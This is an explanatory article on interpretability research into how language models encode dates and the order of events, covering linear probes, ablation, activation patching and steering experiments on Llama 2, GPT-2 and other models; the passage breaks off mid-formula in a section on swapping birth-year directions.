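# How language models represent dates, eras and the order of events

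## How dates are looked for inside a language model

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. It gives every possible next word a probability based on the words so far, and chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude write their answers by repeating this prediction. Good predictions often depend on time. A biography of Dante should mention medieval Florence but not telephones, and a sentence that opens with "Next year" needs a verb in the future tense. Some of the numbers that a model computes may therefore vary with the year the text describes, even though nobody builds a table of dates into the program. Looking for these numbers is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its output.

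### Six things that "time" can mean

The Apollo 11 Moon landing, on Sunday 20 July 1969, illustrates four kinds of information about time. The event's date includes the year 1969, which is a point on a timeline that runs in one direction. Sunday and July are positions in repeating calendar cycles, so Sunday is as close to Monday as to Saturday. The landing also has a place in the order of events. It came before the Watergate break-in of 1972, and a person can know that order without knowing either date. Finally, the landing has a distance from the present, which is 57 years in 2026 and grows every year. A model has no clock, so this distance depends on the year it treats as the present. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) studies that assumed year as a separate question.

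The other two senses concern the model's training. The model is trained on text in some order, so it may learn of the landing early or late. Each text was also written in a particular period. A newspaper from July 1969 and an encyclopedia article from 2020 describe the landing in the language of different times.

These senses are hard to separate in practice. A newspaper from 1969 cannot mention the Watergate scandal, so a measurement that seems to detect when a text was written may only be detecting the dates of the people and events it mentions.

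### Tokens, layers and weights

A model works on tokens, which are chunks of text: a word, a piece of a word or a few digits. In OLMo 2, a family of open models, the year 2002 becomes two tokens, "200" and "2". Each token starts out as a list of numbers from a lookup table, and this list then passes through a stack of layers (GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 96). A layer adds its results to the list:

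new list = old list + output of the attention heads + output of the neurons

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, and that output stays there unless a later layer cancels it. In large models, the stream holds thousands or sometimes tens of thousands of numbers for each token.

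Attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes how much weight to give that token and each earlier one, then adds a weighted mixture of their information. The token "Alighieri" can therefore carry information about "Dante". The models discussed here work from left to right, so only the last token of a name can draw on the whole name, and researchers usually measure there. Neurons work on one token at a time. Each takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, applies a simple rule (such as turning negative values into zero) and passes the result on.

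Many neurons respond strongly to several unrelated concepts, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Researchers therefore look more often for directions, which are fixed patterns across many numbers, than for single neurons that each stand for one concept. A date direction would be one along which the encoded year gets later. A few directions together make up a subspace.

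The weights are the multipliers in all these calculations. They are set during training and then stay the same for every input. An activation is the list of numbers the model computes for one token at one layer. Both can carry information about time. The name "Dante" may produce an activation that encodes a year, and a model trained on old newspapers will have different weights from one trained on recent ones.

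In pre-training, a language model predicts the next token across a very large collection of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each batch to make the right token more probable. This produces a base model, which continues text but hasn't been trained to follow instructions. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of texts, such as sample conversations for an assistant.

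### Fitting a probe

The commonest way to look for a date is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation that researchers fit so that it comes out as the right year. Let A be a table of activations with one row for each name, Y the list of true years and W the weights of the probe. Ridge regression, the version that Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, used on the Llama 2 models, picks the W that makes

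‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

as small as possible. The first term adds up the squared errors. The second penalises large weights, and λ sets how heavily. The solution is

W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

where I is the identity matrix.

Suppose a model had only two numbers in each activation, and take three writers who died a century apart. The activations here are invented.

| Writer | Activation | Year of death | Probe with λ = 0 | Probe with λ = 0.5 |
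|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Dryden | (−1, 1) | 1700 | 1700 | 1720 |
| William Cowper | (0, −2) | 1800 | 1800 | 1800 |
| Oscar Wilde | (1, 1) | 1900 | 1900 | 1880 |

Subtracting the average year, 1800, from Y gives (−100, 0, 100). The formula then gives a weight of 200/(2 + λ) for the first number and zero for the second. Without a penalty (λ = 0), the first weight is 100, so increasing the first number by one raises the predicted year by 100. With λ at 0.5, the weight falls to 80 and the predictions move closer to the average.

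The perfect fit in the fourth column is meaningless, because two weights and an average can match any three years. Swapping the death years of Dryden and Cowper makes the data false, but a probe with weights of 50 and 50 fits them perfectly too. A real probe has thousands of weights and can match many more years in the same way, so researchers fit it on some names and test it on others that they held back.

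They report two scores. R² is one minus the ratio of the squared errors to the squared distances of the true years from their average. For the last column of the table that makes 1 − 800/20,000, or 0.96. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing the average year every time. Spearman's rank correlation ignores the size of the errors and asks only whether the predictions fall in the right order, so the same column scores a full 1. (A real evaluation would compute both on the held-back names.)

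A probe can score well on new names even if the model has no timeline. The model might instead have a separate marker for each century, and the probe could multiply each marker by the right year. To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark hold back a whole block of dates, such as one century, from the probe's training, so that the probe learns no weight for that century's marker. This detects separate century markers, but not overlapping markers that don't line up with century boundaries. Barez and colleagues also recommend a control task, in which researchers fit the same probe to random labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its success on real dates is weak evidence about the model.

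Two other methods work without date labels. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. The direction of largest variation may be unrelated to the year, as in the table, where the second number varies most. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns a long dictionary of directions, or features, and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. Researchers work out what a feature represents from the texts that activate it. This can reveal properties that nobody thought to label, but the dictionary may also contain duplicates and features that never activate.

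### Changing the numbers

A probe reads information from a model but doesn't show whether the model uses it. To find that out, researchers use causal interventions, in which they change an activation or a weight and observe the output.

The bluntest kind is ablation, which removes a neuron, an attention head or a direction. To take a direction w out of an activation h, one subtracts the part of h that lies along it:

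h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

In the toy model this sets the first number to zero, so the probe would give 1800 for all three writers. The important question is whether the model itself still gets their dates right.

In activation patching, researchers run the model on a base input, such as a question about the year Dryden died, and on a source input, such as the same question about Wilde. They then copy an activation from the source run into the base run. If the answer moves from 1700 to 1900, the copied activation carried information that the model used. In steering, researchers add a multiple of a direction to an activation while the model runs. The direction may be the weights of a probe or the difference between the average activations for two groups of prompts.

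Patching a whole activation moves everything in it, the year along with the nationality and the profession. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for the relevant part. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) explains the method with a network small enough to check by hand. The network receives two inputs, each 1 for true or 0 for false, and has to report whether both are true. Its two internal numbers are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and it answers "true" when their sum exceeds 1.8. The inputs (0, 1) give −0.34 and 0.94, so the answer is "false". If the first internal number stood for the first input, replacing it with its value from a run on (1, 1), which is 0.60, should change the answer to "true". But 0.60 and 0.94 add up to only 1.54, so the answer stays "false". Rotating the pair back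 by 20 degrees before the swap makes each number match one input exactly, and the swap then works every time.

Nobody knows the rotation in a real model, so DAS learns it by repeated adjustment on many pairs of base and source inputs. The score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps after which the model gives the predicted answer. Restricting the search to rotations gives some protection against false matches. Barez and colleagues cite work showing that a flexible enough mapping can match almost any network to almost any explanation, even a network with random weights.

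### Why a readable property may go unused

Probes are not enough on their own, because they can read information that the model doesn't use. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this on BERT, a model from 2018 that fills in missing words. Their probes could tell from a word's final activation whether a phrase began there, with 85% accuracy compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer. They then removed every direction that helped, one after another, until no linear probe could beat that guess. BERT's accuracy at predicting words was 94.0% before the removal and 94.2% after. Removing part-of-speech information lowered accuracy from 94% to 62%, whereas removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 90%.

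The phrase boundaries may still have mattered in earlier layers, as Elazar and colleagues suggest. More generally, a model can store the same information in two places and use the second when the first is removed. So if performance drops more after ablation than it does after removing random directions, that is decent evidence that the model uses the information, but the absence of a drop is weaker evidence that it doesn't.

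A network can carry information that it does not need for its task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences with singular subjects, so distinguishing singular from plural could not help. Probes still recovered that distinction from new sentences with about 79% accuracy in one of the networks, where guessing gives 50%, and did hardly better on a network trained on a mix of singular and plural subjects. Much of the information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been trained earlier on something else. A language model trains on all sorts of text and presumably has much more room for such by-products.

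The gap between what a probe detects and what the model uses persists in newer models, and it can appear within a single probe. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe for true and false statements in Google's Gemma 2 9B and broke its direction down into sparse autoencoder features. Of the 100 features closest to the probe's direction, only 12 were among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Ablating 16 features from the overlap flipped the model's answer on 13% of statements, compared with 6% for 16 features that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for 16 random features. A date direction could likewise combine features the model relies on with features that only the probe uses.

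A result from one model may not hold in another. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) compares four models in which a linear method recovers the broader category that a concept belongs to. Editing the directions the method found had a moderate effect on the words that two Llama models predicted but a weak effect in Qwen3 14B, even though the category was often about as easy to recover from that model.

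Even when steering produces the expected answer, it may change several properties at once or work by a route that the model never takes on its own. It therefore shows that the steered activations can influence the answer, but not how the model normally produces it. A failed probe also does not prove that the information is absent. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that, in image models that count objects, activations in the middle layers affected the answer although probes could barely read the count from them. It reports the reverse in the last layer, where the count was easy to read but changing the activations had no effect.

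## Reading the date of a person, work or news story from its name

In the basic experiment on dates, researchers give a model only a name, such as "Blanche of Castile", and try to read a year from the activation at the name's last token. Gurnee and Tegmark ran it on historical figures, works of entertainment and news headlines. Several later studies reuse their lists and probes.

### Three lists of dated names

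The list of historical figures gives the year of death for 37,539 people who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000, including Cleopatra and the astronomer Carl Sagan. Gurnee and Tegmark kept the 350 most famous people to die in each decade. They judged fame by a person's identification number in the database Wikidata, which they admit is an imperfect measure.

The entertainment list has 31,321 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020, each with at least 5,000 page views on Wikipedia between 2018 and 2020. Many titles are too generic to identify a work, so the creator's name comes first, as in "Stephen King's It". A probe could then learn roughly when King was writing and apply that to his other books, so all the works of one creator are in either the training set or the test set.

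Gurnee and Tegmark used 28,389 *New York Times* headlines from between 2010 and 2020. To keep only those that describe a datable event, they took headlines from the first ten pages of the print edition and from five news desks, and dropped any with a question mark. One headline describes pilgrims to Mecca as "Fewer and Socially Distanced", which a human reader would immediately place in 2020.

They ran every entry through the Llama 2 base models (7, 13 and 70 billion weights) and six smaller Pythia models (160 million to 6.9 billion). After each layer they saved the residual stream at the last token and fitted a separate ridge probe to it.

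R² on held-out names rose smoothly through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. This fits earlier work on factual recall, which found that the early and middle layers add facts about a subject at the last token of its name. Larger models gave better results. The Pythia models did much worse than Llama 2, and Gurnee and Tegmark suspect this is because Pythia was trained on 300 billion tokens and Llama 2 on 2 trillion.

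The table gives R² at 60% of the way through the layers. The numbers in brackets come from a more flexible probe, a small neural network with 256 neurons.

| Model | Historical figures | Songs, films and books | Headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.785 (0.775) | 0.788 (0.746) | 0.564 (0.467) |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.804 (0.818) | 0.806 (0.808) | 0.645 (0.656) |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.835 (0.839) | 0.885 (0.884) | 0.746 (0.739) |

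The lists cover different spans of time, so the columns are not directly comparable. A score of 0.835 on a list that covers three thousand years can still leave errors of a century, while 0.746 on ten years of headlines means errors of a year or two.

If the model stored years in a form that a weighted sum couldn't recover, the flexible probe should have scored clearly higher than the linear one. Its score was never more than 0.014 higher, and on the headlines it was almost 0.1 lower with the smallest model, presumably because the probe overfitted to chance patterns in the training names. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as strong evidence that the encoding is linear. However, a linear probe could also recover the year by adding up separate century markers, so the comparison can't show that the model has a single date direction.

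Asking for the release date before giving the title made almost no difference to R². A model processes a name before any text that follows it, so computing the likely facts at that point is useful even when no question has come first. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered R² more than Gurnee and Tegmark had expected. Writing the name in capitals caused a smaller drop, probably by splitting the name into unfamiliar tokens. The only change that clearly helped was adding a full stop to each headline and reading the activation there. A headline's last word may have little to do with its subject, but the activation at the full stop seems to summarize the whole headline.

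### A timeline or a set of century labels?

The main objection to these results is that the model may have only unordered markers for centuries, and the probe assigns years to them. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, calculated that 99.6% of the variation in death years on this list lies between centuries, so a probe that always guessed the average year of the correct century would get an R² of 1.00 after rounding.

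Gurnee and Tegmark tested the objection with a measure they call proximity error, the share of names that the probe places closer to the true year than it places the right name. William Cowper, for example, died in 1800. If the probe puts him at 1760 and puts 12 people from a test set of 100 between 1760 and 1840, those 12 are closer to 1800 than he is, so his proximity error is 0.12. A perfect prediction scores 0, and random placement averages 0.5. A 40-year error raises the score more in periods with many names on the list than in antiquity, which has few.

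They then fitted the probes again with a whole block of dates missing, and tested them on the missing block. These are the average proximity errors for Llama 2 70B:

| List | Missing block | Block included in training | Block left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical figures | One century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | One decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Headlines | One year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

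The error for historical figures hardly changed, whereas it should have risen steeply if the model had only unordered century markers. In the same test on places around the world, with one country left out at a time, the error more than doubled, from 0.071 to 0.164, so the objection is stronger for places than for dates.

The result doesn't rule out features that cross century boundaries. Suppose the model had a feature for the age of sailing ships, active for people from 1550 to 1850. The probe could learn the feature's weight from the 17th and 19th centuries and then place the missing 18th century sensibly between them. Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge this possibility and call their evidence weak. They guess that the model has a mesh of reference points, some coarse and some fine, and represents each date as a mixture of the nearest ones.

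Barenholtz made the gaps wider by dividing the people into five equal-sized blocks by date of death. When a probe on Llama 2 7B was trained without anyone who died between 1600 and 1814, its median error for those people was 97 years, compared with 101 years for the whole list under an ordinary random split. The median error rose to 337 years when the held-out block was deaths from 1815 onwards, and to 509 years when it was deaths up to 1150. R² over all five blocks fell from 0.78 to 0.19. The probe can therefore estimate dates that fall between periods it was trained on, but not dates before or after all of them. If the model represented dates along a straight, evenly spaced direction, the probe should work there too, so the result counts against this simplest picture of a timeline, though not against a curved one.

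The model might also have one date direction for books and another for films, which the probe adds together. Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by training probes with one kind of entry left out at a time. The 70B model's proximity error stayed at 0.149 for historical figures, but rose from 0.144 to 0.219 for headlines and from 0.159 to 0.271 for works of entertainment (they never left out songs, which make up most of that list). The works of the missing kind still stayed in roughly the right order. This would happen if, for example, a probe dated every film ten years too late. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect such a shift, because different kinds of work cluster in different periods. The preserved order makes wholly separate directions unlikely, but the probe's conversion from activations to calendar years depends on the kinds of entry it was trained on.

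The probes had from 4,096 weights (for the 7B model) to 8,192 (for the 70B model). To limit how much they could memorise, Gurnee and Tegmark refitted them on only the largest principal components of the activations. The first few components mostly separated the kinds of entry. Spearman's rank correlation rose quickly as components were added, and R² rose more slowly. Gurnee and Tegmark think order in time is one of the larger patterns in the activations, and that the probe needs extra components to turn that order into calendar years. The quick rise in rank correlation makes it unlikely that the order comes from thousands of small accidents, but a handful of strong features for broad eras would also produce a quick rise.

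### What word associations already supply

In *muddles about models*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepted Gurnee and Tegmark's results but rejected their conclusion. He argued that finding something that correlates with time is different from finding a causal model of time. Testing for a causal role requires experiments that edit activations. Gurnee and Tegmark began such experiments on single neurons that respond to dates. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) uses birth years in Llama 2 7B to study probes that can read a year but fail to change the model's answer when used to edit activations.

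Barenholtz tested how well word co-occurrence alone can predict dates, using older word vectors (GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText). These give every word a fixed list of 300 numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. The vector for "Blanche of Castile" is just the average of the vectors for its words. The same kind of probe, applied to these averages, predicted year of death with an R² of 0.42 to 0.57. A name evidently contains a lot of information about its period. For example, few people since the Middle Ages have had "of Castile" in their names.

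Llama 2 7B reached 0.78 on the same list, so the model adds something. Averaging its input vectors over all the tokens of a name gives only 0.52, and the rest of the gain comes from its layers.

Most of that gain disappears when the fixed vectors stand for people instead of words. Wikipedia2Vec gives each Wikipedia article its own vector, fitted to predict the words around links to that article. For the 63% of figures who have one, these vectors reached 0.80 and Llama 2 7B reached 0.82, a difference within the margin of error. The comparison favors the vectors, because Barenholtz had already matched each one to the right person, whereas the model has to identify the person from a few tokens. It still limits what the original result can show, because a record of which words appear near which people is enough to date those people about as well as Llama 2 7B's activations do.

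Barenholtz also argues that the model's advantage lies in choosing the right century and not in ordering people within it. The median error was 95 years, and within a century the correlation between predicted and true years was only 0.12. This is weaker evidence against a timeline than it looks. Death years on the list have a standard deviation of roughly 450 years, so an R² of 0.78 leaves errors of about √0.22 × 450, or 210 years. Within a single century the standard deviation is only about 29 years. A perfectly straight timeline with random errors of that size would give a within-century correlation of about

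29 / √(29² + 210²) ≈ 0.14

while pure century labels would give zero. The observed 0.12 is close to what a blurred timeline would produce, although overlapping era features could produce it too.

In another test, Barenholtz removed from the activations everything that century labels could predict, and R² dropped to 0.01 or less. This test has a similar problem. The century determines almost all of the year, so removing what it predicts would also have removed a genuine date direction.

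The results for the entertainment list are clearer. In *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, Modell (2026) searched for the function of the release date that a weighted sum of activations predicts best, then the next best, and so on, rather than choosing the year as the target in advance. In every layer of Llama 2 7B, the best-predicted function was almost exactly the year. Many other functions could also be predicted, and after a rotation the top five roughly separated the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s. This is weak support for decade labels, because these five functions had R² values of only 0.34 to 0.44, compared with 0.79 for the year in Gurnee and Tegmark's probe.

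A probe reads the year far better than it reads each decade label, because a wrong prediction usually lands in a neighbouring decade, which is a small error on a timeline but a complete miss for a label. If the decades were unordered labels, the probe should read both about equally well, so the activations probably place neighbouring decades near each other before any probe assigns them numbers. Modell's method is biased towards smooth functions, which gives the year an advantage in the search, but that bias does not affect the R² values on held-back works.

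### The date direction in GPT-2

Researchers can study how GPT-2, a small model from 2019, represents dates without using a list of dated people. Sparse autoencoders break its activations into 768 to 98,304 features, depending on the autoencoder's size. Some of these features respond to calendar years written in the text. Only the largest autoencoders have more than a few features for single years. Most of the other year features respond to a range of years or to a pattern, such as the beginnings and ends of decades.

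The first two principal components of the year features' directions define a plane in which the features lie in order around an arc, so the angle increases with the year. Features unrelated to written years also have an angle in this plane. The one for Saddam Hussein comes before those for Barack Obama and Mitt Romney, which come before the one for Donald Trump. The plane depends only on the features for written years, not on the politicians' dates, so their order in it is hard to explain if the order exists only in a probe.

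The evidence is also limited to plots that label a random selection of the features a person could date, with no score on held-out names. The order has obvious mistakes too. "Medieval" and "fascism" appear at about the same time, and "knight" appears much earlier than either. This may be because the angle partly reflects when a word was common in print rather than the period it refers to.

This date direction does not match any single feature or any principal component of the whole dictionary, so a search for the largest patterns in GPT-2 would have missed it. Grouping the features by the similarity of their directions, without labels, recovered both the cluster of single-year features and the plane. The same procedure did not find the weekdays or the months.

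### Newer models, obscure names and non-Western history

Bai, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Incongruence*, repeated the entertainment test on the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They fitted probes to questions about a work's release date. The rank correlations were 0.87 for Llama and 0.84 for Gemma, with typical errors (root mean square) of 7.3 and 8.2 years. Within five-year windows, Llama's correlations fell to between −0.11 and 0.31. Bai and colleagues conclude that the model encodes broad order but not exact years. They are right about exact years, but the five-year windows add little evidence for it, since errors of seven years would scramble the order within a five-year window on any timeline.

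They also tested whether probes could tell if a person was still alive in a given year, using prompts that named the person and a year up to 30 years before or after their death. The probes did worse the closer the year was to the death. Yet Llama answered correctly about 91% of the time when asked directly when a person had died. The people in that test were famous, among them Albert Einstein and Marilyn Monroe, so the result is weak evidence of how Llama would do with ordinary names. It does suggest that the model can produce a more exact date than a linear probe can find, perhaps because it retrieves the year only when asked for it.

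Instructions can also disturb the encoding. Bai and colleagues fitted probes to questions about the terms of US presidents, with and without an instruction to play a historical character. Role-play raised the probes' error from 2.6 to 10.8 years for Llama and from 2.2 to 5.4 years for Gemma, but the rank correlations stayed above 0.97, so the presidents stayed in nearly the same order. For release dates, the effect was less than a year in both models.

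These replications use models with fewer than 10 billion weights. Barenholtz notes that the strongest claims concern larger models and that the comparison with word vectors should be repeated on them.

Obscure people are harder to date, though by less than the raw scores suggest. In Barenholtz's data, Llama 2 7B reached an R² of 0.82 for figures with a Wikipedia2Vec vector and 0.68 for those without, who are presumably less well known. The death years of those without a vector also vary less (a standard deviation of 396 years instead of 482). With errors of the same size, that alone would lower R² to about 0.73, leaving only 0.05 of the drop unexplained. But everyone on this list had to meet a standard of fame, and truly obscure people could be much harder to date.

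Models' answers also suggest that they learn a name's date from the text that appears around the name. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports that models gave wrong answers to 37–47% of questions about founding years and to less than 1% of questions about capital cities. A model that doesn't decline to answer can always produce a plausible year. The founding years of academic journals were easier than the journals' prominence predicted, and those of towns were harder. Citations constantly put a journal's name next to a year, whereas a town's founding date may appear only in the history section of its Wikipedia article.

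For history outside the West, the evidence again comes from models' answers rather than their activations. *TiEBe* (2025), a test of notable events across countries, found large regional differences in all nine models it tested. For events before 2023, which every model's training data should include, accuracy correlated strongly with a country's GDP. *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025), which includes questions about the years of wars, found that older models such as Llama 2 generally did better in Western languages than in others, and that Llama 2's answers were especially inconsistent in Hindi. A probe trained on famous names from English-language sources could miss these weaknesses. The database behind *HistoryBankQA* (2025), which has more than ten million historical events in ten languages, offers broader material for a new test.

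Even a model that can give the right date may be able to give it in only one calendar. Japan also counts years by the reigns of its emperors, so 1990, when the figure skater Mao Asada was born, is also Heisei 2. *Can Language Models Handle a Non-Gregorian Calendar?* (2025) tested models on the birth years of Japanese people in both systems. Models trained mainly on English did poorly with the Japanese years, and a common mistake was to give the Gregorian year even after three examples in the Japanese format. Models trained mainly on Japanese did reasonably well, but they too did better with Gregorian years.

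## Changing the date a model gives by editing its activations

Llama 2 13B correctly gives 1902 as the philosopher Karl Popper's birth year. A probe can recover roughly that year from the model's activation at the end of his name. If the model's answer depends on the encoding that the probe reads, moving the activation towards later years should make the answer later.

Almost any large edit to a model's activations will change what it writes, so a changed answer isn't enough to show that the edit acted on the model's representation of the date. The answer should move in the direction of the edit and by about the right amount, and edits of the same size in random directions should have much less effect. The edited activation should also stay within the range that ordinary text produces. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) adds a condition called isolation, which means that an edit must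 leave other attributes unchanged. For example, replacing one Nobel laureate's birth year with another's should not change the year the model gives for the prize.

### The time neurons of Llama 2 7B

Gurnee and Tegmark first searched for single neurons whose weights for reading from or writing to the residual stream pointed in nearly the same direction as their probe. When these weights were themselves used as probes, their outputs correlated with the dates of every kind of entry on the lists. For neuron 3610 in layer 19 (L19.3610), the correlation with the release dates of songs, films and books was 0.77. Gurnee and Tegmark call the existence of such neurons very strong evidence that the model uses the time of events, because the neurons formed without any date labels. The search did depend on labels, however, because the probe used to select the neurons was trained on them.

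To test L19.3610, they gave the model a title and its creator followed by "was written in 19", so that the next token would be the digit for the decade. They then pinned the neuron to a range of values, one at a time, on every token of the prompt and recorded the probabilities of the top five next tokens. They tested one famous song, one film and one book, and the predicted decade changed for all three. For comparison, they pinned nine other neurons in the same layer.

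This shows that the neuron can shift the decade, but three prompts can't show how reliably it does so. The comparison is also weak because the nine neurons were chosen only for being the first in the layer. Another neuron with a strong influence on the output might also change the digit, even if it had nothing to do with time.

To see how much the model normally depends on such neurons, Gurnee and Tegmark ablated them one at a time while the model read Wikipedia articles about places and recent entertainment. They listed the ten contexts in which the loss rose most. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right next token, so a rise of 1 divides that probability by about 2.7.

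For another time neuron, L18.9387, the largest rise was 2.25, which cuts the probability to about a tenth of its original value. The text was describing a song that "was released in June 1993 as the fourth single from the album", and the next token began the album's title. Nine of the ten contexts for this neuron were titles of songs or albums, and none was a year. For L19.3610, the largest rise was 1.08. Seven of its contexts were titles, and two were digits of years.

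The titles could be on the list because a model that loses track of the date may pick the wrong album by the right singer, but ablating a neuron for pop discographies would produce much the same list. Ablating L20.7423, which Gurnee and Tegmark classed as a space neuron, also put two digits of years among the ten worst contexts, as many as ablating L19.3610 did. They reported neither the average loss nor any ablations of ordinary neurons, so the lists are best read as illustrations.

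Neurons that respond to years are common. *The Other Mind* (2025) used a statistical filter to find them in ten open models, mostly in the middle and later layers. Their activity correlates with years, but that doesn't show that it affects the date a model gives.

### Moving Karl Popper's year of birth

In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) edited directions instead of neurons and tested them on many more names. They asked four models questions such as "In what year was Nina Foch born?" about 1,000 popular people from Wikidata. For each person, they saved the activation at the last token of the name, 30% of the way through the layers, and the year the model gave. They used the model's answer even when it was wrong, which suits an experiment on what drives the answer.

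They then looked for directions with partial least squares (PLS) regression. Let X be the table of activations and y the list of years, both with their averages subtracted. The first component is the direction w, of length 1, along which the activations have the largest covariance with the years:

w = Xᵀy / ‖Xᵀy‖

The method subtracts the part of X that this component accounts for, finds the next component in what remains, and repeats. It then predicts the year from a weighted sum of the components.

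In Llama 2 13B, whose activations have 5,120 numbers, seven PLS components predicted the birth year with an R² of 0.91. Four components reached 95% of that score, and two reached 80%. The best R² was 0.90 in Llama 2 7B, 0.89 in Mistral 7B and 0.75 in Falcon 7B. With shuffled years, the method found no predictive components.

Heinzerling and Inui call an encoding monotonic if later years always lie further along some direction u. For any three people h, i and j, with h born last and j born first, their activations x must satisfy

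x_h − x_j = a u and x_i − x_j = b u, with a > b > 0

The definition fixes the order of dates but not their spacing, so a decade may cover a longer distance in one century than in another. No real model could meet the definition literally, because two people's activations also differ in nationality, profession and much else. The experiment tests a weaker consequence by adding larger and larger multiples of u to one person's activation and checking whether the stated year keeps rising.

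Heinzerling and Inui call this activation patching, but it is a form of steering. They used 80 edit weights for each direction, covering the range over which the activations of their training names varied. Later layers can partly undo an edit, so they edited five neighbouring layers at once, and up to four tokens around the end of the name. These are some of the answers Llama 2 13B gave for Popper, with the edit weights rescaled to run from −1 to 1:

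| Edit weight | Year with component 1 | Year with component 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1941 | 2012 |
| 0.8 | 1941 | 2012 |
| 0.6 | 1932 | 1968 |
| 0.4 | 1932 | 1957 |
| 0.2 | 1902 | 1929 |
| 0 | 1902 | 1902 |
| −0.2 | 1882 | 1882 |
| −0.4 | 1619 | 1882 |
| −0.6 | 1619 | 1882 |
| −0.8 | 1888 | 1880 |
| −1.0 | 1815 | 1880 |

Editing along component 1 gives birth years for Popper from 1619 to 1941, but the earliest year doesn't come at the end of the range of weights. The answer falls from 1883 to 1619 between weights of −0.3 and −0.4, stays there until −0.7, and then jumps to 1888. The rank correlation between weight and year is still 0.91, because most of the order survives. Component 5 keeps the years in better order (0.98), but the same range of weights moves the answer 110 years later and only 22 years earlier. Component 2 can make the answer later, but never earlier than 1902.

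The correlation between edit weight and the birth year the model gave averaged 0.84 across 100 people whom Heinzerling and Inui had not used to find the directions. The encoding therefore influences the answer, usually in the right direction, but a given edit weight doesn't correspond to a specific year.

They suggest that the jumps and plateaus may come from tokenization and from numbers that appear especially often in the training data, but leave the question open. Llama 2 writes a year one digit at a time, so an edit that changes the second digit from 8 to 6 moves the answer back two centuries at once. That would explain the drop to 1619, but not why a stronger edit reverses it.

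Another possibility is that the years lie along a curve, and a straight-line edit moves the activation off it. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) compared straight-line edits with edits along a curve fitted to the model's activations, using Llama 3.1 8B and questions about ages, letters, weekdays and months. Straight-line edits from one answer to another made probability jump between values that were not neighbours, while edits along the curve moved the answer through the values in between, in order. The paper did not test calendar years, but the jumps in its straight-line edits look a lot like Popper's.

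### Side effects on other numbers

Heinzerling and Inui also applied the directions for one property while asking the model about another. In Llama 2 13B, the birth-year edits changed the stated year of death with a rank correlation of 0.68. Across all the properties they tested, which included population, elevation and latitude, the correlation averaged 0.85 for the intended property and 0.58 for the others. In Llama 2 7B, the edits changed the other properties almost as consistently as the intended one, with average correlations of 0.53 and 0.65 respectively.

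They propose that the smaller model has a general direction from small to large numbers, which it turns into a year or a population depending on the question. The larger model might combine such a direction with more specific ones. Some of the side effects are reasonable, however, since a person born fifty years later should also die later. Rank correlation also does not measure the size of an effect, so a tiny but steady shift can score as high as a large one.

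Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models*, examined the overlap with PLS probes in newer Llama and Qwen models. A probe fitted to the year in which people started work predicted their birth years better than a probe fitted to birth years. The two years have a rank correlation of 0.98, so Takagi and colleagues also measured how well each probe followed one year when the other was held constant. In Llama 3.1 8B, the work-start probe then had a correlation of less than 0.2 with the start of work and more than 0.4 with birth, so it mainly tracked birth year. The side effects among the dates of one life may therefore occur because the model encodes the birth year well and the other dates only through it.

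There is less evidence for a direction that covers every kind of number. Takagi and colleagues expected a shared encoding of magnitude but did not find a single subspace that worked for all the properties. However, years do share some of their representation with other four-digit numbers. When van Adrichem and colleagues swapped a year subspace in OLMo 2 7B, the swap worked more than 90% of the time in early layers, even when the replacement came from a four-digit number that was not a date.

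Part of the overlap may also come from the way researchers find the directions. Huang and colleagues trained a version of DAS that counts changes to other attributes as errors. In Llama 2 7B, it raised the combined score for changing the target attribute and leaving the others unchanged from 57% to 60% on new names and from 57% to 66% on new prompts. These scores are averages over cities, Nobel laureates and three other kinds of entry, so they are weak evidence about birth years in particular. Even this method could not separate a city's latitude from its longitude.

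### Later tests of the effect

*Pretty Linear Liars* turns the birth-year experiment into a swap between two people, using Llama 2 7B and names from the same source. All 8,000 people were born between 1900 and 1999, and the prompt ends with "was born in 19". At the last token of the first person's name, in layer 8, the edit replaces the activation's component along a direction v, of length 1, with the second person's:

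h₁ + (v·h₂ − v·h₁) v

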